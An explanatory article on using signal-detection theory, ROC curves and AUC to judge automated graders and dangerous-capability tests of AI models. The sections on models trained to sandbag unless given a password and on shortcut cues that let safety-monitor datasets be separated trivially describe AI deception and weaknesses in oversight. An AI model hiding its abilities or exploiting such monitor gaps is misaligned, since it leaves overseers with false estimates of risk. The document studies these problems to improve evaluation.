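# Signal-detection methods for evaluating automated tests of dangerous AI capabilities

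## What an automated capability test decides, and how signal-detection theory describes it

Signal-detection theory is a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions based on imperfect evidence. It separately measures how well a decision-maker tells positive cases from negative ones and how readily the decision-maker says yes. Psychologists and engineers have used it since the 1950s, and medical researchers later adopted it to judge diagnostic tests. AI developers and governments face the same kind of decision when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Several recent studies apply the theory to language models, but most are about related tasks, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than tests of dangerous capabilities.

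A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer by Carter Musheno published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes it from two other kinds of test. An ordinary benchmark measures whether a model can perform certain tasks, and an alignment test measures whether it behaves as its developers and users intended. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools the actor already has. A model that obeys its users perfectly can therefore still be dangerous if a user is malicious.

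### What is automated, and what hangs on the result

The simplest of these evaluations are fixed sets of questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's safety assessment of a coding model, lists knowledge tests for chemical and biological risks, such as WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test. Meta uses the results to judge two outcomes: the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to people of high skill. It concedes that the tests do not cover every capability that could matter in practice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests new models, uses two question formats. The model must either select every correct option from a list or write a free answer, which a grader scores against a rubric listing what a good answer should contain.

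Other evaluations, which developers call agent tasks, give the model a job to carry out over many steps with software tools. *ABC-Bench* (2026) presents a set of these tasks for biology. It reports that major AI firms already use the set before releasing models, and that models match or exceed experts on some of the tasks.

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer against a key and can often check whether an agent reached its goal, but free text is harder to grade. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call expert human graders the gold standard but name their cost as one of the main bottlenecks in testing. Testers therefore use automated graders, which are programs, often language models with a rubric, that score another model's answers without a human. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, by Persaud,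 Lee and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research institute, describes a grader for laboratory instructions written by language models. The instructions covered common techniques, which the team chose because someone could use them to make stand-ins for biological threats. In preliminary checks, the grader scored answers about as well as human experts did, but the team wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions about its accuracy.

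Capability test results feed into decisions about release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives an example of a developer's written rules. They set a capability threshold for biological weapons, which is enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop one. They then call for preliminary evaluations on benchmarks, followed by in-depth evaluations that might go as far as safe laboratory experiments with human participants. If the cheap benchmarks determine whether anyone runs the expensive in-depth evaluations, a model that the benchmarks wrongly rule out gets no further testing.

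A test score leads to action only through a rule for which scores count as positive. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes what followed from two sets of test results in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in capability after its evaluations, and the classification brought deployment safeguards and a Trusted Access program. In one of those evaluations, a cyberattack exercise known as TLO, the model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 6 successes in 10 attempts on the same exercise for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to the preprint, no comparable protocol came into force for that model because Anthropic had no threshold for cyber capability.

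Such a rule can err in both directions. If it passes a dangerous model as harmless, the model may reach the public without safeguards. Treating a harmless model as dangerous wastes time and money, and restrictions can keep useful tools from people who defend computer networks or study disease. Developers have lately leaned towards caution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons.

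### From radar to psychology

A radar operator deciding whether a blip on a noisy screen is a plane or merely noise can make the same two errors. The Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed a general theory of such decisions in the 1950s (Acoustics Today, 2021). *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) considers a receiver that takes in a varying voltage and must report whether the source is noise alone or signal plus noise. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applies the idea to people looking for light signals against a uniform background. Tanner and Swets worked in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, which contributed an older idea to the theory. Gustav Fechner had proposed in 1860 that a sensation, such as the felt heaviness of a weight, is a noisy measurement,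 so the pattern of a person's errors reveals how far apart two stimuli are.

### Four outcomes and two distributions

Signal-detection theory calls whoever or whatever makes the decision the observer. When the observer is an automated grader, a panel of experts can supply the reference label, the judgment treated as the truth when checking the grader. Every answer then falls into one of four cells.

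| | Grader passes the answer | Grader fails the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts call it competent | Hit | Miss |
| Experts call it incompetent | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of competent answers that the grader passes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of incompetent answers that it passes. These determine the miss rate, 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate, 1 − F.

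Both numbers are necessary because a grader that passes everything has a perfect hit rate but no ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which someone says "yes, I saw this face" to all 25 faces from an earlier list. That person may have an excellent memory, or may have no memory of the faces and a habit of saying yes. Only testing with faces that were not on the list can separate the two explanations. Wixted adds that researchers still test with items of one kind surprisingly often. Checking a capability test's grader only on good answers is the same mistake.

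A simple model describes how the errors in the table arise. Each answer produces a single number that represents the evidence of competence. This number may be an explicit rubric score or an internal quantity that nobody sees. Competent answers produce higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary within each group because a correct protocol can use unfamiliar wording and a wrong one can be fluent and well organised. The curves showing how often each score occurs among competent and incompetent answers therefore overlap. The grader passes every answer at or above a cut, its pass mark. The hit rate is the share of the area under the competent curve that lies to the right of the cut, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding share for the incompetent curve.

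Moving the cut left raises both rates and moving it right lowers both, without changing the hills. Reducing misses without adding false alarms requires improving the grader so that the hills move apart or become narrower.

### Discriminability and criterion

Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the means of the two hills, in units of their common standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut relative to the midpoint between the means, in the same units. A positive c indicates a strict observer, a negative c a lenient one, and c = 0 an observer with no lean either way. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

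d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion p into a point on the horizontal axis of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A share p of the area under the curve lies to the left of z(p). Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets and statistical packages include the function (NORM.S.INV in Excel).

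Suppose the incompetent answers have a mean of 0, the competent answers have a mean of d′, both hills have a standard deviation of 1, and the cut is at k. F is the area of the incompetent hill to the right of k, so z(F) = −k. H is the area of the competent hill to the right of k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) therefore gives d′. Adding them gives d′ − 2k, and multiplying that sum by −½ gives k − d′/2, the distance from the midpoint between the means to the cut.

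Texts measure the criterion from different points. Landy's handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, measures it from the mean of the negative cases instead of the midpoint. His worked example has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without a signal, which gives d′ = 1.17 under either convention. His c is 0.39, but the midpoint formula gives −0.20 for the same data. A reader who took 0.39 for a midpoint value would therefore mistake a slightly lenient observer for a strict one.

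### Two graders with the same discriminability

Two hypothetical automated graders score the same 200 answers, of which experts have judged 100 competent and 100 incompetent.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Competent answers passed, of 100 | 80 | 93 |
| Incompetent answers passed, of 100 | 10 | 27 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.48 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −0.61 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.43 |
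| Percent correct | 85 | 83 |
| Share of all 200 answers passed | 45% | 60% |

For Grader A, d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. The same steps for Grader B give 2.09 and −0.43. With 100 answers of each kind, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.2, so the difference of 0.03 is well within sampling error, and the graders are about equally good at telling competent answers from incompetent ones. Grader B is more lenient, with a cut more than two fifths of a standard deviation below the midpoint, while Grader A's cut is about a fifth above it.

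Percent correct hides this difference almost entirely, since Grader A scores 85% and Grader B 83%. It also changes with the mix of answers. If only 20 of the 200 answers were competent and both graders kept their hit and false-alarm rates, Grader A would be right 89% of the time and Grader B 75%. With 180 competent answers, the order would reverse, to 81% and 91%. Someone comparing the two on percent correct could therefore pick either as the better grader, depending on which models supplied the answers. Even when the mix is equal, percent correct can differ between people who discriminate equally well. In Wixted's memory example, one participant recognises 84% of old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of new ones, while another recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, but the first is correct 84% of the time and the second 74%.

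A model's score on an open-answer test is usually the share of its answers that the grader passes, so the grader's leniency affects the score. For the 200 answers in the table, Grader A would give a score of 45%, Grader B would give 60%, and experts would give 50%.

The formulas don't give finite values when a rate is 0 or 1, so analysts adjust such rates slightly. If a grader passes none of the incompetent answers, for example, F is 0 and z(F) is minus infinity. Wixted replaces a rate of 0 with half a case divided by the number of cases, and Landy cites a less biased procedure that adds half a case to all four cells of the table, whether or not any is empty. The adjustment makes d′ depend on the sample size. Under Wixted's rule, a grader with a hit rate of 80% and no false alarms has a d′ of 2.8 if it graded 20 incompetent answers and 3.4 if it graded 100. Observing no false alarms in a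 small set of answers only loosely limits the true false-alarm rate, so a d′ calculated from such a set is uncertain too.

The derivation above assumed that both hills are normal distributions and that they have the same spread. One pair of rates cannot test either assumption. The model has two free quantities, d′ and c, and the data supply two numbers, so the formulas fit any result exactly, even when the grader's scores look nothing like two bell curves of equal spread. Testing the assumptions requires several pairs of rates from different pass marks, which analysts plot as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

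### Grader, tested model or whole test: which one is the observer

Studies use the same formulas to measure quite different things. The observer may be a grader, the tested model itself, or an entire evaluation, and a d′ for one is not evidence about the others.

| Observer | A case is | A case is truly positive if | "Yes" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | one answer | experts call the answer competent | a pass |
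| The tested model | one question or request put to it | for example, the request is unsafe | for example, a refusal |
| The whole test | one AI model | the model has the dangerous capability | a result over the threshold |

The two invented graders and the RAND autograder belong in the first row. Most published applications to language models belong in the second. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as the signal and refusal as the yes response. Refusing an unsafe request is therefore a hit, refusing a safe one is a false alarm, and d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. The main finding is that system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, changed the readiness to refuse more than d′. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), the yes response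 is a model's prediction that it will refuse. The experiment gave four models variants of 300 requests on ten topics, from weapons to fraud. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the two formulas to the question of when a model should act, counting an action as a hit if the model should have acted and as a false alarm if it should not have.

None of these three studies measures a dangerous capability, and the criterion c means something different in them than it does for a grader. A grader with a negative c passes more answers, which makes the model under test look more capable. In the refusal study, a negative c means that the model refuses often, so a capability test would underestimate its capability.

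If we treat the whole test as the observer, the cases are AI models, some with the dangerous capability and some without. This version is closest to the release decision. A company that adds safeguards whenever its tests cannot rule out danger has set a low cutoff at this level, accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses. Estimating d′ for the whole test would require many models whose real capability was already known by other means.

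Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the whole test theoretically. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and give the tests a detection rate at each point on it. They estimate a model's danger as the highest severity that any test detects, and assume that no test detects a danger above the model's true level. If policy sets a threshold on the scale, the probability that the evaluation detects a model above it is 1 − exp(−R), where R is the detection rate summed over the interval between the threshold and the model's true level. With R = 1, the evaluation detects 63% of such models. A model that has only just reached the threshold has an R of zero, so the evaluation always misses it. The chance of detection grows as the model's true level rises further above the threshold or as evaluators add tests in that interval.

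In Bova and colleagues' model, tests above the true level always fail, so the model has misses but no false alarms and can only underestimate danger. That fits their aim of putting a lower bound on danger. The model leaves out the possibility that a lenient grader or leaked test questions push a harmless AI system over the threshold. Also, d′ has no finite value when the false-alarm rate is fixed at zero.

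The grader's errors carry over to the whole test. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous when the grader passes at least half of its answers. With Grader A, which passes 80% of competent answers and 10% of the others, a model reaches that threshold when experts would call about 57% of its answers competent. With Grader B, about 35% is enough. Asking more questions reduces random error but does not remove this gap, which comes from the graders' difference in leniency.

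Even a flawless grader would not guarantee a correct verdict on the model. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a 153-person laboratory trial using models from mid-2025, access to AI did not significantly affect whether participants completed the multi-stage work.

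## Where the true answers come from

Calculating a hit rate or a false-alarm rate requires knowing which cases are truly positive. For a capability test, that knowledge usually comes from expert graders. Researchers can also train a model to hide an ability they have already measured, or run a trial to see what people achieve with a model's help. Labels from any of these sources can be wrong, and the errors change d′ even if the grader or test stays the same.

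### Expert graders

Studies that check an automated grader usually compare its verdicts with those of experts and count every disagreement as the grader's mistake. That is reasonable if the experts know much more than the model that wrote the answers, but in biology they often no longer do. Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions from their own sub-areas. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts scored about 33% on a test of molecular biology techniques, while a language model working alone scored 49%. They remark that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate language models' performance.

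Experts who score low on such a test might still judge most answers correctly, because one wrong choice in a list makes the whole answer wrong. On a question with five statements, an expert who judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole question right only 22% of the time. The experts in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Checking a finished answer may be easier than producing one, but an expert who was wrong about one statement in four would still be a poor source of reference labels.

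Rubrics can introduce errors too. In one part of a virology task, Zhang and colleagues accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants. Three of the 10 rubric criteria covered that section, so a person who followed the instructions fully could have lost nearly a third of the marks on the full rubric. The team scored the human answers on the other seven criteria but did not regrade the language models' answers to match.

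### How label error changes d′

Suppose 100 of 200 answers are truly competent and a perfect grader passes exactly those. The experts mislabel 10 answers in each group at random, so they call 100 answers competent, of which 90 are. The grader passes those 90 and the 10 competent answers that the experts called incompetent. Measured against the expert labels, its H is 0.90, its F is 0.10 and its d′ is about 2.6. Its true d′ is infinite, because all the apparent errors are the experts' mistakes.

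Random label error also makes very good graders hard to tell apart. A grader with a true d′ of 4 and no bias toward either answer would have a measured d′ of about 2.4 against the same labels, close to the perfect grader's 2.6.

If the two classes are equally large and experts mislabel a share e of each at random, the measured rates are:

measured H = (1 − e)H + eF

measured F = eH + (1 − e)F

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2e)(H − F), so an error rate of 10% shrinks the gap between the two rates by a fifth. An analyst who knows e can reverse the calculation to recover the true rates. The correction works only if the experts' errors are unrelated to the grader's, and an analyst can't check that from the table of hits and false alarms.

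If the grader and the experts make the same mistakes, the measured d′ can be too high. Grader A, the invented grader, passes 80 of 100 competent answers and 10 of 100 incompetent ones. Suppose the experts wrongly fail 10 competent answers, all of which Grader A also fails, and wrongly pass 10 incompetent answers, 8 of which Grader A also passes. The experts still misjudge 10% of each class, but the result is very different from the one with random errors.

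| Labels used to check Grader A | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| 10% wrong, at random | 0.73 | 0.17 | 1.57 | 0.17 |
| 10% wrong, mostly the same mistakes as the grader | 0.88 | 0.02 | 3.23 | 0.44 |

A language model and a hurried expert could plausibly make the same mistakes, because a fluent but incorrect protocol may fool both. A grader that applies an expert's rubric will also miss whatever the rubric omits, as will the expert who wrote it.

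Using several experts reduces random errors but not shared ones. If three experts each mislabel 10% of answers independently, their majority verdict is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and a perfect grader's measured d′ rises from 2.6 with one expert to 3.8 with three. If all three hold the same mistaken belief about a technique, their majority verdict will be wrong too.

The share of competent answers also matters. If only 20 of the 200 answers are competent and the experts still mislabel 10% of each class, they label 36 answers competent, and half of those are actually incompetent. A perfect grader then has a measured hit rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of about 1% and a criterion of about 1.1. A developer might conclude that the grader was far too strict and lower its pass mark, which would add real false alarms.

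### Models trained to hide a known ability

Experts can't tell from individual answers whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, because a wrong answer from a model that is hiding its ability can look just like one from a weak model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, therefore created models for which they knew the right verdict. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on at least one task unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A second team, which did not know how the first had made the models, had to identify the sandbagging models.

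A positive case here is a model that sandbags, whether or not it is dangerous. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, science questions, tic-tac-toe and a set of hacking challenges, and only the last of these resembles a dangerous-capability evaluation.

The password made the positive labels fairly reliable. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it, and the difference had to be statistically significant. The negative labels were harder to establish because no reliable method can confirm that a model has lost an ability rather than learned to hide it. Each benign model therefore had to stay within five percentage points of the original model's score on every task in the game. Training lowered two benign models' scores on the hacking challenges to about 10 points below the original's, so the team excluded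 those model-task combinations.

In the first phase, the second team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. It flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models, so it judged only one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it could train the models to see whether their scores rose, and it judged two of the five correctly. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one benign model, but its confidence that the other sandbagger was hiding something fell to 49%.

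| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models flagged, of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Benign models flagged, of 3 | 3 | 2 |

The sample is too small to yield a useful d′. With one hit in two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 1% to 99%. With three false alarms in three cases, the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 29% to 100%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team of detectors. The detectors also may not have reported their true confidence, since they could win only by putting at least 90% on each sandbagger and no more than 50% on each benign model.

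The results also depend on how hard the constructed cases are. In an earlier practice round with five simpler models, the detectors caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Sandbagging that arose by accident in ordinary training might be easier to detect than either set, because nobody would have designed it to fool a detector. It might also be harder, since models with a password may reveal their hidden ability more readily than models that underperform for other reasons.

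Even the size of the hidden ability was uncertain. On the hacking challenges, the password raised one sandbagger's score by 13 percentage points, but training on a single worked example raised it by about 35. The gain from the password proves that the model was underperforming, but its score with the password may still be below its full ability. Training could also have taught the model something new. Training raised a benign model's score on the science questions by 10 points, which kept the detectors suspicious of that model.

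### Two biology trials with different answers

Trials with human participants come closer to what a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial in Musheno's primer. The researchers recruited people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model reverse genetics, the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

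In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without AI. The difference was not significant (P = 0.76), but far fewer people finished than the team had planned for (about 40% with AI and 19% without). Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

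That figure is a hit rate if we treat the trial as the observer. If the false-alarm rate was the conventional 5%, the trial's d′ for a doubling of the odds was z(0.36) − z(0.05), or about 1.3. The trial would give a non-significant result about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and 95% of the time if AI had no effect, so this result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

Other outcomes of the same trial favoured AI. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others (P = 0.059), and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. In a pooled analysis of the tasks devised afterwards, the team estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. After the study ended, but before learning which participants had used AI, the team also lowered the trial's pass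 mark, cutting the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure because of experimental constraints.

Zhang and colleagues ran their trial entirely on computers. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between language models and only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and some programming experience, and the team randomly assigned each of them to one condition for a longer coding task.

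The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But Zhang and colleagues describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, and their other figures suggest that 4.16 is an odds ratio too. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is only about 3.5 times as high but close to the 18% that would result from multiplying the odds by 4.16. Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

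| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Setting | Laboratory, eight weeks | Computer, up to 13 hours per task |
| Assignment to AI | Random | Partly random, partly alternating |
| Success means | Completing three laboratory tasks | Solving biology problems |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |

Both trials used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Suppose one of these models scores above a developer's threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test. If a truly dangerous model is one that helps novices complete laboratory work, an analyst who took the result of Hong and colleagues as the truth would count the score as a false alarm. If it is one that helps novices solve difficult biology problems, an analyst who relied on the result of Zhang and colleagues would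 count the same score as a hit, even though the model's answers, the grader and the threshold are identical.

Both labels could be wrong. The first treats a weak negative result as proof of no effect. The second isn't independent of the test, because the trial included the Virology Capabilities Test as one of its eight problem sets. Novices scored 28% on it with AI and 5% without. Anything that makes the benchmark a poor guide to real danger, such as leaving out manual skill, also affects the trial. The benchmark and the trial will tend to agree even where both are wrong, as Grader A and the experts did when they shared mistakes. Participants in both trials could also switch between models, so the results apply to a group of models and don't give a label for each one.

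*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials, treats them as complementary because one measures physical execution and the other measures knowledge and reasoning. It also describes a case neither trial covers, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or robots carry it out. The manual difficulties that held back participants in the laboratory would then largely disappear, so the computer-based result would be the more relevant reference.

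Before either trial appeared, Ho and Berg identified problems with treating laboratory trials as conclusive. They argue that trials could overstate the help AI gives if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. Trials could also understate it, since a real attacker might have more time and motivation than a participant. Both concerns apply to the laboratory trial, where participants received the materials and equipment but had only eight weeks.

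SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks well-run laboratory trials above benchmarks as evidence, but warns that people may take a trial's result to mean there is no risk when it means the trial's design can't detect the risk. SecureBio estimates that a large trial costs millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for developing a benchmark, and expects researchers to repeat trials perhaps once a year rather than for every new model. It proposes using the few available trials to find out which benchmark results track real-world help, so that the benchmarks can serve as a cheaper substitute. That would require trials on several models that differ enough to show whether benchmark scores and human success rise together.

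### Labels that a trivial cue can recover

A test with correct labels can still look better than it is if its positive and negative cases differ in some incidental way, because a grader can then separate them without judging what it is supposed to judge. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) looked for such differences in datasets for testing safety monitors, programs that watch an AI agent's actions and flag harmful ones. Safety monitoring is related to testing for dangerous capabilities, but it is a different task.

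One of the datasets, LinuxArena, contains recordings of agents working in live software environments. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 576 distinct recordings, 176 of attacks and 400 of honest work, and scored each only by the average length of its commands, treating shorter commands as more suspicious. They measured how well this separated the two groups with the AUC, the chance that a random attack scores as more suspicious than a random honest recording, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Command length reached 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 0.94.

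If the scores followed the equal-variance model, command length's AUC of 0.91 would correspond to a d′ of about 1.9, not far below Grader A's 2.1. But a command's length is a very poor guide to what the command does. A monitor that also has an AUC of 0.91 on these recordings may have learned to recognise attacks, or it may be responding to the same incidental difference in length. The relevant baseline for the monitor is therefore the 0.91 from command length, not the 0.5 expected from guessing.

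Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't conclude that the dataset is invalid. They looked more closely at one monitor's scores on 270 recordings in which people had written the attacks and a Claude model had produced the honest work, a difference in origin that could itself affect command length. Command length had an AUC of about 0.91 across this set. Among recordings with roughly similar command lengths, its AUC fell to 0.61, while the monitor's was 0.90. The monitor was therefore doing more than ranking recordings by length, although it could still have been responding to some other incidental difference.

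In a second dataset, AgentHarm-Traj, every step from the harmful source file was labeled unsafe and every step from the benign file was labeled safe. Unsafe steps made up 525 of the 731, so a rule that calls every step unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.84, even though its false-alarm rate is 100%. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of unsafe calls that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

A check of a capability grader could have the same flaw. If experts wrote all the competent laboratory protocols and a weak model wrote all the incompetent ones, a grader could score well by recognising the experts' style. It might then fail in practice, where a single model writes both good and bad protocols. Testers can reduce this risk by taking competent and incompetent answers from the same models and by reporting how well simple cues, such as answer length, separate the two groups.

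## Building and reading an ROC curve

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe a grader at one pass mark. Many graders give a score instead of a verdict, so testers can set the pass mark at different points, and each setting produces its own pair of rates. An ROC curve plots these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis.

### From a score table to a curve

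Suppose an automated grader scores each answer from 1 to 5. Experts have correctly judged 100 of the answers competent and 100 incompetent. These numbers are invented, like those for Graders A and B.

| Points | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent answers (positive) | 50 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Incompetent answers (negative) | 2 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 50 |

At the strictest pass mark, 5 points, the grader passes 50 competent answers and 2 incompetent ones, so H is 0.50 and F is 0.02. Lowering the pass mark to 4 adds the answers in the next column and raises H to 0.75 and F to 0.16. Every answer passes at a pass mark of 1, and none passes above 5. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis*, a programming lesson, does the same in code by trying every distinct score as a threshold, from highest to lowest.

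| Pass mark | F | H | Area added under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.478 |

Straight lines join the points. A tester can reach any position on a line by passing some answers at random. For example, passing every answer scoring 5 and a random half of those scoring 4 gives an expected H of 0.625 and F of 0.09, midway between the points for the first two pass marks. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, a medical article, notes that readers can use the plot to choose a threshold if each point is labelled with its pass mark.

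A grader that guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its curve is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect grader's curve passes through the top left corner. The five-point grader's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Lowering the pass mark from 5 to 4 adds 25 hits and 14 false alarms, while lowering it from 3 to 2 adds 7 hits and 19 false alarms.

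### The area under the curve

The last column of the table contains the areas of the strips between neighbouring points. Each strip is a trapezoid whose area is its width times the average of its two hit rates. For the strip between pass marks 5 and 4, that is 0.14 × 0.625, or about 0.088. The areas of the five strips add up to an AUC of about 0.86.

Counting pairs gives the same AUC. Pairing each of the 100 competent answers with each of the 100 incompetent ones makes 10,000 pairs. The competent answer has the higher score in 7,971 pairs, the two tie in 1,168, and the incompetent answer has the higher score in 861. Counting each tie as half gives 8,555 out of 10,000. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the AUC is equivalent to Wilcoxon's much older statistic, which compares two groups by rank.

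The AUC needs no assumption about the shape of the two distributions because it depends only on which answer in each pair has more points. If the grader gave 1, 2, 10, 50 and 1,000 points instead of 1 to 5, the order of the answers would stay the same, and so would the curve and the AUC. A d′ calculated from one pair of rates does assume a shape, because the z function converts each rate into a distance on a normal curve.

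If both distributions were normal with the same spread, the AUC would equal the share of a standard normal distribution below d′/√2, so an AUC of 0.86 would correspond to a d′ of about 1.5. But the five-point grader's d′ falls from 2.05 at a pass mark of 5 to 1.34 at a pass mark of 2. Analysts can examine such a drop with a z-ROC, which plots z(H) against z(F).

The AUC still depends on the choice of answers. The same grader will get a higher AUC on a set with many obviously wrong answers than on one whose wrong answers are plausible. The number of score levels also matters. A finer scale would usually reveal a curve that bulges above the straight lines, so the trapezoids tend to underestimate the area slightly.

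### What the area hides

A developer has to use the grader at one pass mark, and the AUC does not describe its performance there. The five-point grader has an AUC of 0.86, but depending on the pass mark, it can miss half of the competent answers and pass 2% of the incompetent ones, or miss 9% of the competent answers and pass half of the incompetent ones. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, says that a change in the AUC has little direct clinical meaning and cannot show how a test will affect patients.

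Two graders can also have the same AUC but very different curves. The mirror grader in the next table swaps the five-point grader's score distributions for competent and incompetent answers and reverses the order of the scores. For example, it gives competent answers the top score as often as the five-point grader gives incompetent answers the bottom score.

| Points | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
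| Mirror grader, competent answers | 50 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 2 |
| Mirror grader, incompetent answers | 9 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 50 |

The mirror grader and the five-point grader have the same AUC, but their curves cross between false-alarm rates of 0.16 and 0.25. At a pass mark of 5, both graders pass half the competent answers, but the mirror grader passes 9% of the incompetent ones and the five-point grader passes only 2%. At a pass mark of 2, both pass half the incompetent answers, but the mirror grader misses only 2% of the competent ones and the five-point grader misses 9%. So the five-point grader is better if false alarms must be rare, and the mirror grader is better if misses must be rare.

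Much of the area can also come from parts of the curve that no one would use. More than half of the five-point grader's AUC comes from false-alarm rates above 0.50, where a single straight line joins the last two points. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* found a similar problem in a study of doctors reading bowel scans. The doctors' scores covered only part of the range of false-alarm rates, and the area under the extrapolated part dominated the AUC. Different fitting methods extended some doctors' curves very differently.

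### Hit rates at low false-alarm rates

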